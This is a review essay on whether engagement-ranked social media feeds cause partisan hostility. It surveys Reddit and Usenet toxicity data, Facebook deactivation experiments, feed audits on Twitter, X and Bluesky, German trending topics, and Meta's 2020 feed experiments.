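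Later research has dealt with some of these problems. Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, in *The offline roots of online hostility*, linked Danish Twitter users' posts to administrative records and found that people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts, which a habit of answering surveys in a certain way can't explain. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries, putting either the online or the offline questions in the first half of the survey and the other set at the end. The standardized association between online and offline hostility was still 0.77, and it was above 0.5 in every country.

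Bor and colleagues also expected people with stronger affective polarization, meaning more dislike of the other side, to be more hostile, but found no evidence of this. Wanting status did predict hostility in every country. Their measure of polarization was fairly crude, since it asked about supporters and critics of the government rather than particular parties. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating hostile messages as a sign of how people feel about their opponents.

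### Political forums attract rude people

Reddit allows a much larger test that doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. In *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, Mamakos and Finkel (2023) examined whether people who comment in partisan communities are also ruder when they discuss films or programming. They used an existing measure of how much each subreddit's commenters overlap with those of left-wing or right-wing political subreddits. They classified the 467 most lopsided subreddits as partisan and the 2,084 closest to the middle as nonpartisan, and removed political comments from the nonpartisan group.

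About 1.05 million users had commented at least five times in both partisan and nonpartisan subreddits. The correlation between their toxicity in the two was 0.47, and 0.60 among people with at least 20 comments in each. Mamakos and Finkel then compared them with 5.26 million users who had commented only in nonpartisan subreddits. In the average nonpartisan subreddit, people who also commented in partisan subreddits on one side were 13% more toxic than people who commented in none, and those who commented in partisan subreddits on both sides were 26% more toxic.

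These differences are modest. If toxicity followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who commented on both sides would be more toxic than a randomly chosen nonpartisan about 65% of the time. Some of the "partisan" subreddits, such as r/librarians and r/wrestling, were not about politics and were included because their commenters leaned strongly to one side. The differences were larger for people who commented in explicitly political subreddits.

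Mamakos and Finkel tested the alternative that people learn to be rude in partisan forums and take the habit elsewhere. They followed users over time and found that how much users had commented in partisan forums explained almost none of the variation in their toxicity in nonpartisan subreddits. This doesn't quite contradict Zoizner and Levy's evidence that toxicity spreads among allies on Twitter, because Zoizner and Levy measured how toxic the accounts around each user were rather than how much the user had commented.

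The result for people who commented on both sides may also help explain why out-group messages are ruder than in-group messages. If combative people are more likely to seek out opponents, cross-party replies will be ruder on average even if nobody changes their tone when replying to opponents. A researcher could remove this effect by comparing each person's replies to opponents with the same person's replies to allies.

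### Rudeness before ranked feeds

If ranked feeds caused most of the rudeness online, older forums should have been more polite. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest are from Usenet, a system of discussion groups that predates the web and had no engagement ranking. They used Perspective to score the comments and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. The table shows their results for discussions of news:

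| Platform | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Facebook | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 19% |
| Reddit | 2018 | 9% |
| Telegram | 2018–2022 | 2% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | 7% |

Usenet's news groups were at least as toxic as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and its political groups were about as toxic, at 8%. Usenet did not rank posts by engagement, so such ranking is not necessary for people to be rude to each other at roughly the current rate.

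The differences between the platforms are harder to interpret. Usenet and Voat, a site similar to Reddit, both did little moderation, so Voat's high figure may have more to do with who used it than with moderation. On Reddit, 9% of comments about news were toxic, compared with only 1% of comments in the science data. The subject and rules of a community can evidently make a large difference within one platform.

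Avalle and colleagues also found that longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments on almost every platform. But toxicity did not generally rise as a conversation went on, and it didn't seem to drive people away. They suggest that disagreement between users makes some conversations longer and more hostile.

This is good evidence that online rudeness is old, but weaker evidence about hostility between parties. The scores cover rudeness of every kind, and people who used Usenet in 1995 were not representative of the public. The percentages also count the comments people wrote and don't show how often anyone read them, which is what a ranking changes.

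### Countries and events

Feelings towards opponents have moved in different directions in countries that adopted much the same technology. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, compared 12 OECD countries over four decades and found that affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose by less in five other countries and fell in six. If the internet were the main cause, one would expect affective polarization to have risen in most of the other countries.

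The inference is weaker than it looks, however, because a common cause can add to polarization everywhere while other causes outweigh it in some places. Suppose social media widened the thermometer gap by 3 degrees in every country, and calmer party politics narrowed it by 8 degrees in one of them. Polarization there would fall by 5 degrees, even though social media had made it worse. In a 2020 draft that covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues wrote that the trends fit changes more distinctive to the US, including growing racial divisions and partisan cable news, better than explanations such as the rise of the internet. In the abstract of the published version, they left that judgement out and wrote only that they relate the trends to possible explanations.

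Differences between age groups in the US also support this view. In *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that an index of political polarization had risen twice as much over 20 years among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group used social media much less. This is strong evidence that people did not become polarized mainly by using social media themselves. Social media could still have polarized older people indirectly, if politicians and television hosts learned there to attack opponents and older people then watched them on television.

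The survey of 30 countries also found large differences in hostility between countries. People reported how often they had seen people like them face online hostility, from ridicule to harassment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.18 in Sweden and 0.46 in Turkey, with the United States near the middle. Countries one standard deviation more democratic scored 0.05 lower, and countries one standard deviation more economically unequal scored 0.03 higher.

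Bor and colleagues think that inequality makes people compete harder for status, which makes their discussions more hostile both online and offline. They found more status-driven people in less democratic countries, but weaker evidence linking status-seeking to economic inequality. Age also mattered, because young men were consistently the most hostile group and adults under 35 made up 50% of the population in the United Arab Emirates but only 28% in Sweden. Because the data come from a single survey, they can't show whether political conditions cause online hostility or the reverse. Platforms may also moderate some languages less carefully than others, which would produce differences between countries even if their people were equally hostile.

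Within a country, hostility rises and falls with the news. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) tracked American Twitter users through the 2020 election year and attributed every major shift in hostility to offline events. The events also provoked hostility in people not previously inclined to it, so fixed personalities are only part of the explanation. The reaction was strongest in the most hostile and politically uniform networks. Politics may therefore start hostility that the network then increases, which fits a combination of the two views better than either alone.

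### What happens when people leave a platform

If platforms mostly reveal existing hostility, people who leave one should feel much the same about their opponents afterwards. In several experiments, researchers have paid people to leave. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became less polarized in their views on policy, but their feelings towards the two parties did not change by a statistically significant amount.

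*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) describes a much larger experiment. According to the design reproduced in Techdirt's *Social Media's Electoral Power*, the team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to stay away for one week. The effects on affective polarization were close to zero for both platforms, and the sample was large enough to estimate them precisely. The six-week group took part in politics less, mainly online.

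These results count against the idea that continued Facebook use sustains Americans' dislike of their opponents at its current level. They don't show that Facebook never contributed to it. A few weeks away may not undo opinions that formed over a decade, and the people who left still lived among relatives, politicians and journalists who used social media. The experiments also measured feelings, not whether people who are hostile online start more arguments at home when they leave Facebook, as one might expect if they bring their hostility with them.

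In the experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that Nejla Asimovic and colleagues published in 2021, leaving Facebook worsened people's views of other ethnic groups. According to CSMaP's *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization?*, the effect was more common among people in ethnically homogeneous areas, which fits the idea that their online networks had been more mixed than their offline ones. Someone in a town where nearly everyone is Bosniak may know Serbs and Croats mainly through Facebook, and would lose most of that contact by leaving the site. In a mixed town, neighbours and colleagues can still provide it.

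An experiment in which people give up a platform compares it with whatever they do instead. An American who gives up Facebook and watches more partisan television may end up liking the other party no more than before, and the platform will look harmless. If the same person spent the time with a politically mixed group of friends, the platform could look harmful.

The idea that offline networks matter is sensible, but the Bosnian evidence for it is also fragile. The study had only about 350 participants, according to Tech Policy Press, and it concerned ethnic groups rather than parties. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and could not reproduce the main effect, as they report in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Testing the effects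 of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*.

### Who gets to see the hostility

The main reply to this view is that a hostile minority exists everywhere, but a platform's design determines how many people see it. Suppose 3% of the posts on a platform are hostile. If every post is equally likely to appear, someone who reads 100 posts a day will see about three hostile ones. If the same people write the same posts but the ranking makes each hostile post three times as likely to appear as a non-hostile one, that reader will see eight or nine, because 3 × 3/(3 × 3 + 97) is about 8.5%.

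Hostile users have an advantage even without help from a ranking. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, combined surveys with 9.25 million posts from 2019 to January 2021. Hostile users tended to be more interested in politics, to know more about it and to take part in it more. They also posted more and had larger audiences:

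| User | Posts | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Average hostility | About 420 | About 220 |
| 1.5 standard deviations more hostile | About 900 | About 370 |

Multiplying posts by followers gives about 92,000 possible views for the average user and 333,000 for the more hostile one, or 3.6 times as many. This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from separate models and many followers never see a given post. But it suggests that hostile people benefit from a chronological feed because it favours frequent posters.

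The study supports both sides. It suggests that hostile people are often the ones who care most about politics, and changing a feed will not alter that. It also implies that a platform could reduce the hostility people see by limiting how many posts from one account appear in a feed. Bor and Petersen themselves argue that the internet seems so hostile because hostile people are more visible there, so they and their critics disagree less than it first appears.

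A stronger objection is that design could have a large effect on everyone's hostility even if differences between people are stable. If a new ranking algorithm doubled every user's hostility, the most hostile people would still be the most hostile, and the correlations on Reddit would hardly change. Bor and Petersen's surveys partly address this objection because average hostility was similar online and offline, but only if people reported their behaviour accurately. The experiment that hid toxic posts and the research on rewards for outrage also both suggest that the same person's hostility can change.

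Researchers could test the competing explanations by following the same people as they move between platforms. If people bring their hostility with them, someone who is abusive on X should be about as abusive on a platform with a chronological feed. If engagement ranking is the main cause, that person should gradually become less abusive as the rewards for attacks shrink. If the network is the main cause, the change should depend on whom the person meets on the new platform. Researchers would need to account for people who move because they already want a calmer place.

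Another test is the timing of changes in hostility. If hostility comes mainly from people and politics, it should change little when X alters its ranking weights and much more around elections and political violence.

This view also implies that restricting a small number of accounts would reduce hostility more than changing the ranking for everyone. The data from the eight platforms only partly support that. Extremely toxic users were rare, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, but most active users had written at least one toxic comment. Removing the extremely toxic users would still leave a great deal of occasional rudeness from everyone else.

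## Do ranked feeds show more hostility than unranked ones?

If engagement ranking is a major cause of partisan hostility, a person's ranked feed should contain more of it than their unranked feed, whereas the two should look much alike if platforms mostly reveal hostility that forms elsewhere. Researchers have compared feeds on Twitter, X and Bluesky, a smaller platform with a similar design. The ranked feeds on Twitter and Bluesky contained more hostile or toxic posts, but the size of the difference depends on what the researchers compared them with.

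### How an audit works

In a typical audit, a volunteer installs a browser extension that records the posts at the top of their ranked feed. At about the same time, the researchers collect the posts that person would have seen under another rule, usually the newest posts from accounts they follow. People or classifiers then rate both sets. Because both sets are for the same person at about the same time, that person's politics and the day's news can't explain a difference between them.

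The usual measure is

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{hostile share of the ranked feed}}{\text{hostile share of the baseline}} - 1$$

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. In this invented example, 12% of the posts in a ranked feed are hostile:

| Baseline | Hostile posts in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 10% | 20% |
| Random sample of the platform's public posts | 6% | 100% |
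| Posts the user says they want to see | 4% | 200% |

All three figures are for the same feed. The first measures what the ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts. The second measures how far the feed misrepresents what people on the platform post, though some of that difference is due to whom the user follows. The third compares the feed with what the user would choose on reflection.

Ranking also affects the first baseline, the chronological feed. People follow accounts that a ranked feed once showed them, and users may have learned to write posts that rank well. Both would make the chronological feed more hostile than it would be on a platform that had never ranked posts, so an audit may understate the ranking's total effect.

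### Twitter in early 2023

Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports the most direct test of partisan hostility. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while covering the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

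The two feeds differed as follows:

| Political tweets that | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed hostility to the author's out-group | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

A political tweet in the ranked feed was about a fifth more likely to be hostile to its author's opponents than one in the chronological feed. On average, that meant about one more hostile tweet in every ten political tweets. Most of the hostility, however, was present without the ranking, in tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

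The ranking also showed people more posts from their political opponents, contrary to the common worry about "filter bubbles". Some of the extra hostility may therefore have come from opponents attacking the reader's side, as well as from allies attacking opponents.

After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Milli and colleagues asked about these feelings straight after each tweet, so the results show an immediate reaction that may not last.

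Readers can misjudge an opponent's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar. GPT-4 could not process images or videos, but its biases differ from a partisan reader's, so the agreement makes the finding more credible.

For each tweet, the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for politics, this supports the critics' claim that engagement is a poor guide to what people want.

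If so, a platform might reduce hostility by giving people what they ask for. The researchers took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the ten with the highest scores. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The new feed didn't improve readers' feelings about either side any more than Twitter's did.

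People apparently objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at them. A platform that followed their wishes could therefore produce a feed that was pleasant to read but still full of contempt for the other party. Milli and colleagues found a possible remedy. Rating tweets on a three-point scale produces many ties, and when they broke these in favour of the less hostile tweet, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. However, they could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

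The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The effects on hostility and on feelings about opponents held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, so the sample's political makeup probably does not explain them. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because X has changed its ranking several times since.

### Values and replies on X

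*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, helps to explain why people can dislike the political posts that a ranked feed shows them. The study covered 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility, tolerance and hedonism. The researchers then collected posts from each participant's "Following" and "For You" feeds and assessed which values the posts expressed.

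The posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with the user's own values, while posts from followed accounts tended to reflect them. For example, someone who strongly values tolerance might follow accounts that share this concern and still see many posts in "For You" that celebrate dominating other people.

The researchers trace much of this to replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the work, states that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein makes a narrower claim in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), where he says the meaningful mismatch appeared when people replied. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more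 common actions.

Replies are rare, but they could still matter a lot to a post's score if they are weighted much more heavily than likes. In the weights that X released in August 2026, a predicted reply counts for 5 and a predicted like for 0.5. As a rough calculation, if replies were 6.8% of a person's predicted actions and likes were all the rest, replies would contribute 0.068 × 5 = 0.34 to the score and likes 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47, so replies would supply about 42% of the total. The weights in force during the audit were probably different, but any formula that valued replies much more than likes would also give replies a disproportionate share of the score.

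The pattern was stronger among Democrats, who often replied to posts that conflicted with their values and then saw more of them. Epstein told 404 Media he didn't know why. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to answer posts they dislike. The second explanation fits poorly with the replies Singh and colleagues collected in the same year, in which Republicans crossed party lines far more often than Democrats did. But those were replies to political posts, while the audit covered everything in people's feeds.

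News reports described these results as evidence about "ragebait", which the measurements don't fully support, because a post can conflict with someone's values without being hostile. A cheerful post about getting rich might do so for a reader who prizes humility. The study is also observational, so it cannot establish that people's replies caused the mismatch. It is better evidence about how ranking by engagement can produce feeds that don't match people's values than about how much partisan hostility X shows them.

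X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded on the platform. He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said the problem was over because July's change in favour of replies between mutual followers had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the change a "15x boost", but the published weights show a fourfold rise, from 5 to 20.

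Bier's admission is valuable because he had seen X's internal data and had little reason to invent a fault in his own product. His claim of improvement is weaker evidence, since he had an interest in making it and gave no figures outsiders could check. Repeating the 2024 audit on the current ranking would be a good test of that claim.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who audit X can study only the ranking the company uses. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed and invite people to use it, so researchers can design the ranking themselves and randomly assign people to it. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) did this around the 2024 US presidential election, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

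They enrolled 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and asked them to keep an assigned feed as their default for eight weeks. The instructions were to log in twice a day, to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, and to complete a weekly survey. In all, 1,834 people opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The three feeds worked like this:

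| Feed | Posts it drew on | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Popular posts from the past day and week | Predicted chance that the user would engage |
| Chronological | Posts from across Bluesky | Newest first |
| "Diversified extremity" | The same popular posts | As for engagement, with adjustments to political posts |

The adjustments lowered a political post if it was toxic or if its author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised it if it was constructive. A formula from the team's pilot gives an idea of how gentle such adjustments can be:

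$$\text{score} = \ln(\text{likes}) \times \frac{0.965\,T + 1.02\,C}{T + C}$$

Here $T$ and $C$ are Perspective's scores for toxicity and constructiveness. The fraction is close to 1.02 for a constructive post with almost no toxicity and close to 0.965 for a toxic post with almost no constructiveness. A constructive post with 1,000 likes would therefore tie with a toxic one that had about 1,480. Toxic posts could still reach the top, but they had to be more popular.

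#### What people saw

The engagement feed showed more toxic, moralized and emotional content than the chronological feed, and the difference grew after the election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content had the largest increases, roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase after the election for political posts alone.

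These percentages cannot be compared with the Twitter results. Milli and colleagues' baseline contained only posts from accounts the user followed, whereas Bluesky's chronological feed drew on posts from across the platform and closely matched their average content. The Bluesky figures therefore show how much popular posts differ from ordinary ones, but not how much ranking changes what people would see from the accounts they chose to follow.

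Brady, Doyle and colleagues also compared posts from inside and outside each user's network. Posts from outside were more toxic in every week of the study. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, against 10.0% of posts from inside. A ranking that brings in popular posts by strangers can therefore make a feed more toxic even if it doesn't favor toxic posts from the user's own contacts. This fits the earlier evidence from Twitter that replies were more toxic between people further apart in the network.

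Bluesky grew during the experiment, with posts, likes and follows increasing more than tenfold between August and December 2024 as people left X and the election approached. In a sample of 2,862 Bluesky users, those who had joined since September were no more toxic than older members, but they expressed slightly more moral outrage. All three groups in the experiment experienced the same influx, so it can't explain why their feeds differed, but it could be one reason the gap widened after the election.

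The redesigned feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed in both periods. Some of this reduction was bound to happen because the ranking formula penalized toxic posts directly. When Brady submitted the plan to *Nature*, one referee similarly wrote that this outcome sounded "almost like a manipulation check", meaning a test of whether the algorithm worked as designed. Kellogg Insight instead presents the reduction as a by-product of limiting extreme users and writes that the team did not specifically tell the algorithm to moderate content.

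The redesigned feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such content. The researchers found two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of the posts that Perspective classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed favoured. These posts were typically reasoned arguments that ended with an indignant sentence. Second, the most frequent posters wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so limiting their reach removed some of both.

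The content measurements vary in quality. The team's original classifier for "intergroup" posts (those about social groups) agreed with human coders only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time, but they took the examples in its prompt from the same set of posts they used to test it, which may have inflated that figure. The classifiers for moral and emotional content agreed with the coders 82% and 76% of the time, respectively.

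#### What people believed about others

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with the engagement feed did not think toxicity was more common or more acceptable than people with the chronological feed did. Both groups greatly overestimated how common it was. About 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, but before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the figure by about 33 percentage points. People with the engagement feed gave estimates about 4 points lower, even though they saw more toxic posts. After the election, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

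People with the engagement feed also estimated other users' tolerance of toxic political posts to be lower than the chronological group did. The gap was about 5 points on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate), both before and after the election. Northwestern correctly describes this as a loss of accuracy, but the loss was small. Before the election, the chronological group overestimated other people's tolerance by about 2 points, and the engagement group underestimated it by about 3. The group with the redesigned feed was almost exactly right.

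Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often appear alongside objections to them, so readers conclude that their network disapproves. Participants with the engagement feed also disapproved more themselves, judging toxic posting about 4 points less appropriate than the chronological group did. Seeing more toxicity may have put them off it. This fits poorly with the idea that ranked feeds teach users to regard abuse as normal, at least over eight weeks.

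The engagement feed led people to think that their own side disliked the other side more strongly, particularly after the election. This belief could matter if partisans try to match what they think their group feels, but it doesn't show that participants themselves came to dislike their opponents more.

Participants' political positions barely moved. The researchers measured how extreme their answers were on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care, using a 100-point scale. No difference between the feeds was statistically significant, and on average the engagement group was less than half a point more extreme than the chronological group, both before and after the election. However, another referee had warned that effects on attitudes in this kind of research are usually smaller than an experiment of this size can detect. The results make a large shift in eight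 weeks unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

#### What people did

The feeds made little difference to how participants behaved. Northwestern University reports no significant change in posting, liking or sharing. One supplementary analysis by Brady, Doyle and colleagues found some differences, most of them contrary to the critics' predictions. Engagement with toxic content was 1.56 percentage points lower with the engagement feed than with the chronological one, engagement with negative content was 4.39 points lower, and engagement with posts about social groups was half a point higher.

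So few people in the study engaged with toxic posts that the team's standard statistical models did not work properly, and they had to use another method. The lack of an effect on toxic engagement is therefore weak evidence.

These actions are rare, and if most people ignore toxic posts, a small minority must provide much of the engagement that makes some of them popular. A ranking based partly on popularity across the whole platform then shows those posts to the majority as well.

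After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as a sign that the trade-off between reducing divisive content and satisfying users may be overstated. The number of logins did not differ between the groups, but this is weak evidence about whether a company would lose users, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day and login counts do not show how long people stayed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a feed that suits them might not suit the more mixed audience on X.

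### Trending topics

Besides ranking posts in feeds, X shows users a ranked list of trending topics, which are subjects attracting unusual attention at that moment. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) analysed 17.7 million tweets from topics that trended in Germany between April 2021 and July 2023.

They distinguished two kinds of opposition that most researchers combine. *Antagonization* portrays someone as an enemy or threat, or demeans them personally. *Criticism* objects to what someone does or proposes while accepting them as a legitimate opponent. "The minister's heating law will bankrupt pensioners" would count as criticism, and "the minister is a parasite" as antagonization. The distinction is hard to apply. The two authors disagreed about 256 of the 1,000 tweets they both labelled. A language model labelled the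 rest, and they had to correct their overall estimates for its errors.

For four months, they could compare the trending topics with a random sample of German tweets:

| Type of tweet | Trending topics | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonization | 32.5% | 18.2% |
| Criticism | 20.2% | 12.0% |

Trending topics contained nearly twice as much antagonization as the random sample, but also much more criticism. Among tweets that opposed someone, 62% were antagonizing in the trending topics and 60% in the random sample. The trending list therefore seems to lead people to subjects with more conflict, without making the conflict much nastier. A list of major news stories would probably also contain more antagonization than a random sample, even if an editor had chosen the stories, because a random sample includes a lot of talk about everyday subjects such as food and football.

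Users also shared critical tweets more than antagonizing ones. On average, critical tweets got 2.18 times as many retweets as tweets that opposed nobody, and antagonizing tweets got 1.62 times as many. This complicates the earlier finding that posts mentioning the out-group get more shares, because legitimate criticism may account for some of that advantage. If so, a ranking that distinguished criticism from antagonism could show less hostility without hiding political disagreement, and might lose less engagement than platforms fear.

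Of the tweets from accounts on the right, 48.8% were antagonizing, compared with 28.4% from accounts on the left. Pournaki and Olbrich note that the right was mostly in opposition during this period, and other research has linked being in opposition to incivility. They also say they can't separate the algorithm's effects from those of users, who make a topic trend by tweeting about it and then tweet more because it is trending.

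### Feeds that are harder to audit

All these researchers studied platforms where most posts are text. None examined TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts, where people watch a stream of short videos, many of them by strangers. Milli and colleagues note that TikTok's ranking reportedly predicted how long a user would watch each video, along with likes and comments. Someone could watch a video that insults the other party for a minute without doing anything that other users can see.

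The standard audit is hard to apply to these video services. Someone who follows only a few accounts has no useful chronological feed to compare with the ranked one. Tools such as Perspective analyze only text, so they miss a mocking voice, a facial expression or a misleading edit. An auditor could instead ask volunteers to share their viewing histories and compare those videos with a random sample uploaded in the same language on the same days. This would show whether hostile videos were overrepresented. To learn whether watching one hostile video led the platform to recommend more, the auditor would also need to vary what people watched, perhaps with test accounts.

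## Does changing the feed change how people feel about opponents?

A ranked feed can show people more hostility without making them dislike their opponents more, because they may skip the insults or may already have made up their minds. To test whether feeds change these feelings, researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to altered feeds and then asked them how they felt about the other party. Turning ranking off, or showing people fewer posts from their own side, made no measurable difference to affective polarization. It fell slightly in two experiments that moved particular kinds of posts up or down, although the larger one provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests.

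### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, so they could change the feeds of consenting users directly. Meta did not pay the academics and had no right to block their results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the team had predicted that this would reduce affective polarization, but it made no significant difference. Users spent much less time on both platforms, and their feeds changed a lot. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.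 On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, also for three months. The change was promising because some of Facebook's own researchers had complained that toxicity was especially common among reshares. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news as a result. Their polarization did not change significantly, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by CITAP, a university research centre.

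Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that echo chambers drive people apart. They recruited 23,377 Facebook users and, for a random half, lowered every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Over three months, the average feeds looked like this:

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
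|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's politics | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Leans the other way | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the team's eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed significantly. The team also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little digital experience. After correcting for the number of tests, they found none in 272 comparisons.

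These results make a large effect unlikely. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures. In a later American sample, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap was 35 degrees, so 0.12 would be about 4 degrees. They calculate that their sample could detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or about 0.7 degrees.

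The team offers several reasons why so little changed. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and most people also hear about politics from friends and television. Opinions rarely change much during a heated campaign. Adding like-minded posts might also do more harm than removing them does good, but for ethical reasons the team did not test this.

In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the experiments show the limits of changing feeds to depolarize people. That conclusion is fair for these three changes, but the researchers did not use hostility to choose which posts to remove in any of them.

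In the chronological experiment, people who kept the ranked feed were not using Facebook's usual algorithm for part of the study. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. People with the ranked feed therefore probably saw less misinformation than usual during that period.

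Random assignment still gave a fair comparison with the feed Meta was running at the time, but the experiment is weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. The dispute is mainly about misinformation. However, if the emergency measures also made the ranked feed less hostile, the experiment would have understated any benefit of switching to a chronological feed.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

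The Meta experiments removed ranking for people who had often used it for years, and its effects might not disappear in three months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the switch in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American X users to use either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people turned ranking on, some turned it off, and the rest kept their usual feed as a comparison.

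Turning ranking on moved people's political views to the right. Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, the results were:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of chosen policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
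| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Turning ranking off did not have the opposite effect. Among people who began with the ranked feed, those who switched and those who stayed differed by no more than about one percentage point on any of these outcomes.

Gauthier and colleagues think the last row of the table helps explain why. X's ranked feed contained 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. The researchers found that if these people had opened their chronological feeds at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

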